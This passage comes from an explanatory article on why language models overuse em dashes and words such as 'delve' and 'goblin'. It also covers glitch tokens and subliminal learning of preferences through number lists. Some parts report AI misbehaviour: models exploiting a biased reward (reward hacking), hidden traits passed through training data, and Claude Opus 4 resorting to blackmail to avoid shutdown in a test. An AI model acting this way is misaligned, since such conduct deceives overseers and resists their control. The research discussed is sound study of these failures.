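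Freeburg also did not retrain any model. The claim that post-training determines the outcome rests mainly on comparing finished models, which, as Freeburg acknowledges, differ in their pretraining text, their sample conversations and much else. A cleaner experiment would post-train two copies of one base model, varying only whether the preferred answers contained dashes.

Freeburg also acknowledges that the theory as a whole can explain either result. If a model uses many em dashes, post-training amplified the tendency, and if it uses few, post-training suppressed it. Platt illustrated this fault with the chemistry professor who could explain either bond length. Freeburg suggests a test that the theory could fail, which is to pretrain a model on text with very little markdown, such as books or transcripts of speech, and see whether it uses few em dashes before any post-training. Nobody has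 a suitable pair of models for this yet.

### Old books, short sentences and human taste

Goedecke favors a different source in the training data, older printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning large numbers of printed books in February 2024, and he assumes that OpenAI did something similar between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If the scanned books were older than the pirated ones companies had used before, they would have contained more dashes. According to a study he cites, dash use in English peaked around 1860 at about 0.35% of words, compared with 0.25–0.275% in recent decades.

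The timing is suggestive, but the amounts don't fit GPT-4.1. A rate of 0.35% is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, so a model that perfectly imitated the average text of 1860 would write about a third as many as GPT-4.1 does, which is fairly close to GPT-4o's rate. Some novels have far more. Figures from the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Em Dash* work out to 7.8 per 1,000 words for *Moby-Dick* and 11.1 for *Jane Eyre*. GPT-4.1 would have had to learn its punctuation almost entirely from books like *Jane Eyre* and its vocabulary from somewhere else.

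Goedecke also sees this difficulty and asks why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*. He doesn't know when OpenAI began scanning books, or whether the scanned books really were older than the pirated ones, since pirated collections include many old works that are out of copyright. To test the theory, researchers could pretrain two small models on the same text, except with some of the modern books replaced by nineteenth-century ones for one model, and compare the models' use of dashes and their vocabulary.

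According to the brevity theory, models overuse the em dash because training rewards short answers and a dash saves words. Maria Sukhareva, a writer whom both Lamba and Goedecke discuss, asked models to paraphrase sentences containing em dashes and found that the new versions were longer. Goedecke replies that paraphrasing may lengthen any sentence, so she also needed to test sentences without dashes. He adds that a comma would be just as short in the common pattern "it's not X — it's Y". And a model trained to save tokens could save far more by leaving out padding.

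A more direct test would vary the pressure on a model to be brief and count its em dashes. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a language model further with a penalty for length. It learned to choose the shorter of two ways of saying the same thing, even in constructions that had not appeared in the training. If pressure to be brief causes models to overuse em dashes, the same training should make a model use more of them, and a penalty for short answers should make it use fewer.

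Another theory is that models overuse em dashes because the people who graded their answers rewarded their own dialect. OpenAI hired many graders in African countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, and a popular explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" is that the word is more common in African English. Goedecke checked whether the same could be true of em dashes and found that they made up 0.022% of words in a dataset of Nigerian English, roughly a twelfth of the general rate. This is good evidence against the theory, although the two figures may come from different kinds of writing. Standard keyboards have no em dash key, so informal typing probably contains few em dashes in any country.

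People can also enjoy reading a mark that they rarely type. 99% Invisible quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the podcaster Theo Von that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes." He thought there were now too many. In November 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would finally obey users who told it to avoid them.

Altman's remark deserves considerable weight because he is the only person in this dispute who could have known what OpenAI did. But he didn't say how the company added the dashes, whether through grading, sample conversations or something else. Nor did he say whether GPT-4o's predecessors already had a milder form of the habit, which users then came to like. His remark also concerns only ChatGPT, and Claude and DeepSeek models used em dashes at high rates too.

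Goedecke says he doesn't know how to prove or disprove that raters' taste was responsible. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) offer a method in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, which studies "rather than", another phrase that language models use often. They checked whether the phrase was more common in answers that raters chose than in answers they rejected. They also gave pairs of sentences, with and without the phrase, to reward models, which are programs that predict raters' preferences and supply the reward during training. Both comparisons favored the phrase. Researchers could easily repeat them with em dashes.

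### What follows from zero dashes in Llama?

Llama models write one token at a time, like the other models, and the em dash is as short and flexible for them as for GPT-4.1. If those facts were enough to cause overuse, Llama models should overuse the dash too. But Freeburg's two Llama models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words. Freeburg also found no en dashes or double hyphens in their essays, so the two models weren't using either in place of em dashes.

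In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers found similar differences among 27 models given five short prompts. Eight Llama models wrote no em dashes. Palmyra X4, from the company Writer, also wrote none, but its successor, Palmyra X5, had the highest rate, at 2.17 per 100 words. That is only about eleven dashes in 500 words, but the difference from zero is hard to attribute to chance. Chambers set the temperature to 0.7 for every model, so differences in that setting cannot explain the results.

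These results rule out any theory in which generating text token by token is enough by itself to make a model overuse the em dash. A weaker form of the hedging explanation remains possible, in which post-training sharpened the probabilities in some models but not others, or Meta trained the habit away. Differences in training would then have to explain why one model has the habit and another doesn't, though hedging might still explain where in a sentence the extra dashes fall.

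The newest models strengthen the case against structural theories. In June 2026, Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, that models overuse the mark because developers give the most weight to the best writers, who use it constantly. He added that the default behavior had hardly changed because the training data hadn't. By September, measurements by the marketing agency Graphite showed that the behavior had changed. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, puts the em dash rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 88% below that of human articles written before ChatGPT. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite found 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 0.015 in Opus 5.5.

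Druck suspects that developers now train models to avoid well-known signs of AI writing, but Graphite's data cannot show which training decisions caused the drop. The drop also doesn't show where the habit came from, since a company can train away a habit without knowing its cause.

The most plausible explanation for ChatGPT's em dashes is that the model learned to use them at an ordinary rate in pretraining, and OpenAI then increased that rate because people liked them. Altman's remark is the main evidence for this explanation, and the large differences between models are consistent with it. There is no comparable testimony for Claude or DeepSeek, and researchers have not yet run the experiments that could distinguish between the other theories.

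| Theory | A prediction that could fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level hedging | Excess dashes fall mainly where the continuation is open | Nobody seems to have tested it; Llama's zero excludes the purely structural form |
| Brevity | Training with a length penalty increases dashes | No direct test; Goedecke notes that a comma is often as short |
| Older scanned books | Adding old books to pretraining increases dashes | Timing fits if OpenAI scanned books when Anthropic did; GPT-4.1's rate is three times the 1860 peak |
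| Markdown | A base model pretrained with little markdown uses few dashes | Untested; Freeburg found that avoiding markdown nearly removed dashes in some models and barely affected others |
| Raters' taste | Raters and reward models prefer the same answer with dashes | Altman's remark supports it for ChatGPT; no direct test with dashes |
| African English | Dashes are more common in the raters' dialect | Evidence against: 0.022% of words in a Nigerian dataset, compared with 0.25–0.275% generally |

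## Where do pet words such as "delve" and "goblin" come from?

Chatbots overuse certain words as well as certain punctuation. ChatGPT's best-known example was "delve", and by early 2026 some of OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins in their metaphors. Outside researchers had to study "delve" using another company's models and paid participants, while OpenAI could trace the goblins using its own training records.

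### Twenty-one overused words

In biomedical abstracts, the word "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. Words can become more common for reasons unrelated to chatbots, as "omicron" did. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) therefore took the words whose use had risen most and discarded those whose rise could be explained by new science or world events, until they had 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real papers published in 2020. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had, including "intricate", "showcasing", "underscores" and four forms of "delve".

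Juzek and Ward list the possible causes: the pretraining text, the sample conversations used in post-training, the model's architecture, algorithms such as the one that divides text into tokens, the request for scientific writing, and human feedback.

If ChatGPT simply used these words as often as it read them, they should be about as common in the kinds of text it learned from as in its own writing. Juzek and Ward checked biomedical abstracts, preprint abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection made up mostly of news. "Delves" appears 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts and at most 3.2 times in any of these. They conclude that ChatGPT's rates far exceed the others for the focal words in general, but their figures clearly support this for only 16 of the 21. "Surpasses", "surpassing" and "realm" are more common in the preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's, "boasts" is more common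 in the news collection, and "aligns" is about as common in at least one of the collections as in ChatGPT's abstracts. The check is good evidence that ChatGPT did not simply copy "delves" from such text, but it is little evidence about the sample conversations, which OpenAI has not published.

The same study tested the theory that African raters rewarded words from their own dialect. In the International Corpus of English, which collects text from many countries, the 21 words were not especially common in Nigerian English or any other variety. But most of the national collections contain only about a million words. A word used once per million words would appear about once in such a collection, so the test could easily miss a dialect that uses it two or three times as often. The test was very unlikely to miss a dialect that used "delve" as often as ChatGPT did, which was 218 times per million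 words across its four forms. The result therefore rules out the idea that ChatGPT simply uses the word at the Nigerian rate. However, raters may have liked the word slightly more than other people do, and training may have amplified that preference.

Outsiders can't access the base model behind ChatGPT, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2 as a stand-in. They ran the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites through its base and chat versions and measured per-word entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words.

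| Text | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 | 0.565 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 | 0.747 |

Post-training made Llama more confident about both kinds of text, but its entropy fell by 0.18 more on ChatGPT's text. Llama has the same architecture before and after post-training, so Juzek and Ward infer that post-training probably causes the overuse of these words.

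The extra drop of 0.18 in average entropy is too large for the 21 words to explain. They make up about 0.11% of ChatGPT's abstracts, or one word in 900, so each occurrence would have to remove about 165 units of entropy, when the average word had fewer than 2. Other features of ChatGPT's prose must account for nearly all of the difference, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they cannot attribute it to the 21 words. The chat version had also been trained on both sample conversations and human feedback, so the comparison could not separate the effects of the two. With Llama 3 and 3.1, the extra drop was smaller, at 0.08 and 0.06.

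Their word counts are better evidence against architecture as the explanation. When they repeated the exercise with GPT-4o Mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million words, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. As with the em dash, writing one token at a time cannot by itself explain such a difference between models.

### Do raters prefer these words?

The feedback theory predicts that people choose texts containing the pet words. In a first test, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without these words and showed no significant preference overall. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already knew it as a sign of AI writing. Juzek and Ward had also told ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made some abstracts worse.

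Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a list of words taken from Llama's own output. They had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 each continue about 9,850 half-finished abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the post-trained model's, an 84-fold increase, although the base model used the word only once or twice. The list includes some words by accident, such as "radar", but it contains 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of AI.

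The post-trained model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. From these, Juzek and Ward picked 30 pairs of similar length that differed as much as possible in their use of the listed words. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers who rate answers for AI companies. After excluding 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

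Juzek and Ward report that this preference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but that calculation treats every rating as independent. The same 30 pairs were rated by 213 people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The study also includes a regression that allows for this and gives a very small p-value, but it tests whether the preference differs from 0%, not from the 50% expected of an indifferent group. The regression's figures imply a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, for a p-value of about 0.13, so the participants may have had no preference.

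The study also has no direct evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing any of their original 21 words. Participants chose the wordier version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. However, excluding hurried participants could have hidden a real effect, because Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality.

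### Can a 52% preference multiply a word 84 times?

Suppose the preference is real. Besides rewarding the answers people like, preference training usually penalizes a model for moving too far from where it started. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. In the idealized case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β). The standard model of raters sets the difference in reward between two answers at ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the first. Putting these together gives:

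new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The odds are the probability of writing the preferred version divided by the probability of writing the other one. A 52.4% preference gives odds of 0.524 / 0.476, or 1.10.

| β | Factor by which the odds increase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.8 |
| 0.02 | about 120 |

With β at 0.1, a common setting, one round of training would make the preferred version 2.6 times as likely relative to the other. An 84-fold increase would take a β of about 0.02, or between four and five rounds at 0.1, if each round started from the previous round's model and the raters' taste stayed the same. Training pools the raters' choices, so a slight preference can matter even though each rater chooses almost at random. About 4,600 comparisons would give a 90% chance of detecting a 52.4% preference.

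So a slight preference could be enough, but the calculation's assumptions favor the theory. The 52.4% applies to whole abstracts that differ in several listed words, so the preference for any single word is probably smaller. Raters may also start to dislike a word once they see it often.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the last step in this chain, from reward to habit, by training models with a reward deliberately biased toward certain wording. On both datasets, the models learned to exploit the bias, and the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased score leveled off or fell. A reward that favors particular words can therefore produce a verbal habit, but the experiment doesn't show whether human raters supply such a reward.

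### The word "serendipity"

Juzek and Ward attribute the differences between Llama's base and post-trained versions mainly to human feedback, arguing that nothing else in post-training is known to cause overused words. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides a counterexample. Parikh asked 105 language models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". That word ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 different answers, so the models weren't choosing the most familiar word.

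The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, released a copy from each stage of training, so Parikh could see when the model began choosing the word. The base model never chose it in 199 attempts. After training on sample conversations, the model chose it 14% of the time. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then cut the figure to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. In this case the sample conversations created the habit and the later stages weakened it, which is the opposite of what the feedback theory predicts.

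Only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples contain "serendipity". In some of them it is the output of a random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. These examples may explain the model's answer, but nobody has retrained the model without them. Two smaller models with the same kinds of training stages never answered "serendipity" in 50 attempts per stage. Naming a word on request is also different from overusing it in prose. Comparing only the base and final models could not have shown any of this. The same stage-by-stage count for "delve" or "nuanced" would test the feedback theory much better than is possible with Llama.

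Open models can also be poor stand-ins for commercial models because they may not have the habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted uses of a contrastive sentence pattern in Mandarin that is typical of AI writing. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for human writers, but ten of twelve open models used it fewer than 0.5 times.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

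OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company checked GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. These figures show that the words had become more common, not just more noticed, but the rise could still have come from a change in what users were talking about.

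After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the goblins were concentrated in one setting. Users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor". That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the responses' goblin mentions. Its rate relative to other responses was therefore:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly, and a 78-fold difference is strong evidence against such a trend. But the "Nerdy" system prompt asks for playfulness, which might lead any model to mention goblins, and the people who chose "Nerdy" might talk more about fantasy games. Either of these would also concentrate the word in "Nerdy" conversations.

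OpenAI then had its coding agent, Codex, compare replies generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Since the tasks were the same, differences in what users ask about cannot explain this. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but 76.2% requires at least 21. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the score, a result at least this high would occur in 21 datasets only about once in 75 tries.

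However, the replies that mentioned creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, and that may be why they scored higher. Researchers could check this with a counterfactual edit, in which they replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the reply unchanged and score it again. OpenAI does not report such a test or the size of the difference in reward.

The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt as in replies with it, so the prompt's wording cannot be the full explanation. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from replies with the prompt to those without it. That is plausible, but something else in training that favored goblins everywhere would also have raised both rates in proportion.

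Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how readily such a habit spreads. They trained small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B used the word in 60% of replies under that prompt and 51% under the rest. When the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", the closest to Nerdy, the rate was 62 percentage points lower under the other prompts, so the habit hardly spread. This is some evidence against direct transfer, although Zhao and colleagues taught the word through examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning on much larger models.

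### A loop through the training data

OpenAI also describes a less direct route. Developers reuse replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. If rewards have led the model to use "goblin" in some of those replies, the next round of training reinforces the habit, possibly through examples that lack the Nerdy prompt. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also appeared suspiciously often, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

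Copying alone only moves a model toward the rate in its examples, so the loop needs a source of extra goblins. The Nerdy replies, which mentioned goblins 78 times as often as other replies, could have been one. If they made up 2.5% of the examples, the same share as in ChatGPT's traffic, the average goblin rate in the examples would have been 0.975 + 0.025 × 78, or about 2.9 times the ordinary rate. A model that learned from these examples without seeing the Nerdy prompt could nearly triple its ordinary rate in one pass. OpenAI has not published the actual proportions, and "many" examples is too vague to compare with the rate in human writing.

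GPT-5.5 offers the best evidence that the habit had become independent of the Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI never offered the setting publicly with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Neither the Nerdy prompt nor the people who selected it can explain that rise. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI identified the cause.

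OpenAI could test whether the Nerdy reward was the source by retraining a model from the same starting point with only that reward removed. If it was the source, the goblins should largely disappear. If they persisted, the existing creature examples or something else would be sustaining them, and a second run with only those examples removed could test that. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together. If the goblins then disappeared, that would reveal little about their origin, because the filter alone might have removed them whatever the source. Even so, OpenAI's case is much stronger than the one for "delve", because its investigators could inspect the reward directly instead of guessing at it from the tastes of volunteers.

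People can also pick up pet words from chatbots and return them to training data through their own speech and writing. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts, screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favors, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a chatbot's words after a short conversation with it. This influence also complicates studies of raters, since people recruited in 2025 may like a word partly because they learned it from chatbots.

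### Have newer models lost the habit?

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied partly on an instruction. Gizmodo found that the system prompt for Codex told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that let users remove the instruction. Nobody seems to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so it isn't clear from public evidence whether the changes to training worked.

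Counts of other words suggest that models stop overusing some words and start overusing others. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers do, but tells readers what something is not at 12 times the human rate. According to Franzen, the same research identified 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Claude Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as people writing on the same topics. InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026) reports that one of these is "dependable", which the model uses at 23 times the human rate.

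This turnover would occur if developers removed the words that users complain about but left in place whatever produces them. It would also occur if nobody targeted particular words and each new model had different training data and rewards. To find out which explanation is right for "dependable", Anthropic would have to count the word at each stage of training and check which rewards favored it.

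## When does an oddity trace back to the training text?

A data artifact is an odd behavior caused by a peculiarity of the training text or of how developers processed it. Finding a plausible source in the text is not enough to show that a habit is a data artifact, because pretraining text contains some example of almost anything and people who look for a source usually find one. Investigators can also count how often the suspected text occurs, or use the explanation to predict odd behavior that nobody has seen yet. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected text. If the habit persists, the text was not necessary. The text probably contributed if the habit disappears, but remains when the same amount of other text is removed instead.

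### Glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that certain strings, called glitch tokens, made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. A model asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" might produce an unrelated word, and some replies to such requests insulted Watkins.

Developers choose a model's tokens before training it. A program starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, at 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-3. SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of someone who posted constantly in a Reddit forum where people count upward together, and the name was common enough in the sample to become a token. If the text later used for training contained few of those posts, the token would hardly ever appear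 there.

Merging can also leave behind tokens that almost never occur. The program created "GoldMagikarp" as a step toward a token for the full username, and kept both. Text containing the username then uses the longer token, so the shorter one is almost never used.

Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when it processes the token. A token that hardly ever occurs in the training text is unlikely to get a useful embedding. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins explain that they first noticed the odd tokens because the tokens' embeddings lay closest to the center of the whole vocabulary. One might expect to find embeddings there if training never gave them a particular meaning.

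OpenAI had not published its training text, so outsiders couldn't count how often the strings appeared in it. But the theory predicts that other models have glitch tokens too, and that their weights show which ones. Land and Bartolo automated the search in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Their method examines the vocabulary, looks for signs in the weights that a token received little training, and then prompts the model to see whether it mishandles the token. The prompts could have proved the predictions wrong, but the method found under-trained tokens in many models.

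The theory also explains why models that use the GPT-NeoX vocabulary don't seem to have such tokens in the same way, an exception noted in a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. The developers of GPT-NeoX built that vocabulary from the same collection of text they used for training, so a mismatch between the two was less likely.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

In 2024, many chatbots answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. That October, the research lab Transluce suggested that Bible verses and dates were interfering. Its software finds the neurons, or units inside the model, that are most active during a reply, and groups them by the kind of text that usually activates them. When a Llama model made the 9.11 mistake, the active groups included neurons for Bible verses and for dates such as September 11. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, just as September 11 comes after September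 8. With these neurons silenced, the model answered correctly.

This is evidence about the model's computation, because changing the neurons changed the answer. But one corrected answer is weak evidence that the Bible in particular caused the error. The question has only two likely answers, so any disturbance strong enough to change the model's wrong answer will correct it. A good control would silence the same number of unrelated neurons and include comparisons the model already gets right.

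A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce* used the same software on a different mistake, Llama's claim that "berry" has no r's. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader silenced them, Llama correctly counted two r's. However, someone who keeps silencing groups of neurons until the answer changes will probably find one that works and can then make up a reason for it.

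The neurons' labels may also be too narrow. A neuron that responds to Bible verses might respond to any numbering system in which 11 follows 8, including software versions and the sections of a manual. Or the model may compare the digits after the point as whole numbers. All of these theories predict the 9.11 mistake, but researchers could use other pairs of numbers to tell them apart. Dates cannot explain an error on 9.45 and 9.8, because no month has 45 days, and verses cannot explain an error on 214.11 and 214.8, because no book of the Bible has 214 chapters. To show that verses in the training text caused the problem, researchers would still have to train a model without them.

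### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where the training text seemed unrelated to the resulting behavior. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning.

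Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no such instruction. The two students differed only in the numbers they were trained on, so the data must have caused the gap, but that doesn't explain how numbers could transmit a preference.

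Number lists transmit the preference mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights. This counts against the theory that the numbers have a hidden meaning (747 might suggest aircraft, and therefore eagles), because any model that had learned the same associations should then pick up the preference. Hidden meaning better explains a related effect in ordinary prose. According to *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, text that reads as a reasonable reply to its prompt can pass a sympathy to a different kind of model. The transfer is imprecise, and training on pro-Stalin text sometimes produced a love of Lenin.

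Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists. Given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's list about 53% of the time. They conclude that the two sets aren't meaningfully separable and that no specific number causes the preference. That goes too far, because a student trains on 10,000 lists, and a signal that is very weak in one list could still be easy to detect across all of them. If the classifier's small advantage is real, its average scores for two sets of that size would differ by about seven standard errors.

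#### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some numbers are entangled with some animals. A model has far more tokens than dimensions to represent them, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". The teacher would then write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would also raise the probability of "owl".

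Researchers found that telling a Qwen model "You love the number 23" raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%, without any training. When they stopped the teacher model from using low-probability tokens, which should include many entangled ones, the success rate of subliminal learning fell from 60% to about 28%.

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues counts against this theory as the main explanation. They shuffled the numbers within each of the teacher's replies before training the student. The same numbers appeared just as often, so any entangled tokens were still there, but transmission fell drastically. Schrodi and colleagues later found that students still acquired the preference when the training data excluded entangled tokens.

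The evidence from prompting is also hard to interpret, because telling a model to love a number is different from training it on lists of numbers. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, points out that "entangled" can mean, among other things, that an animal and a number become more probable together or that the model represents them similarly in its output layer. In Llama 3.1, this similarity predicted the effect of prompts less well in the 70B model than in the 8B one (average correlation 0.108 versus 0.188). Velmurugan concludes that none of these measurements shows how training transmits a trait.

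Entanglement may still matter in some cases. In an experiment in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the trait was a favorite digit, and token overlap predicted how strongly the trait would leak. But a digit is itself a number, so it is much more closely related to the training data than an owl is.

#### A shared direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism that depends on shared weights. They recorded a model's activations under a prompt such as "You love cats", subtracted its activations under a neutral prompt, and averaged the differences. The average is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activations to push the model toward cats. Adding it also slightly changes which digits the model writes, in a way peculiar to that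 model. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those digits by learning a similar vector, which then makes it favor cats. Another model represents cats differently, so imitating the digits doesn't make it favor them.

Students showed almost none of the preference when Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, and they acquired it when the researchers removed the prompt and added the vector. These results alone don't exclude entangled tokens, because removing the cat vector should also make any cat-linked number less probable. But the vector theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more a vector changed the original model's preferences when added directly, the more of the preference the student tended to learn, with a correlation of 0.75. Four of the vectors had no effect, and the preferences for those four animals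 did not transfer.

Evidence from images separates the theories better. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on number lists to interpret text for an image generator, which then drew the student's preferred animal more often. Links between output tokens can't easily explain this, because the generator uses the student's internal representations rather than the words it would write. Much of the change was a constant shift, as the vector theory predicts. The theory also fits the finding in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) that students come to prefer animals related to the teacher's favorite, sometimes with a larger increase than for the favorite itself.

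Undoing the change along the vector removed more than half, but not all, of the student's new preference, so the vector explains only part of it. Shared weights aren't sufficient either, since van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B.

The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In Qwen, the effect grew and then shrank as the addition was made larger, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an addition the same size as the one Cloud and colleagues used.

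| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

When students were tested with a prompt they hadn't trained with, the prompt they had trained with made almost no difference to the result, so the preference barely showed unless the test repeated the training prompt. Nief and colleagues call the whole phenomenon an artifact of LoRA. That explanation fits the open models they tested, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it may not apply to OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found stronger effects.

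#### Retraining on selected numbers

Training a student takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it many times and test directly which parts of the data matter. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, estimated how much each token contributed to the preference. They ranked the data by this estimate, divided it into ten equal parts and trained separate students on each. The equal sizes matter because a student that trains on less data may learn less of everything.

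For one Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the top-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as the full dataset. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and ranking whole lists instead of tokens was nearly useless for an OLMo model. Divergence tokens gave better results. Schrodi and colleagues had identified these as the places where teachers with different favorite animals would write different tokens. They make up about 10% of the data, and excluding them from training largely suppresses the effect.

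The preference comes from the data, often from a small part of it. But the same numbers would probably have little effect on a model with different starting weights, so the data is only part of the explanation.

### Did stories about bad AI make models bad?

In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. A year later, the company suggested that the model had learned such behavior from text that portrays AI as evil, as Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

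Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had already tested a version of this theory by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Each took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. The researchers then tested each base model on thousands of scenarios that offered a choice between a good and a bad action. The scenarios were split into two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set only.

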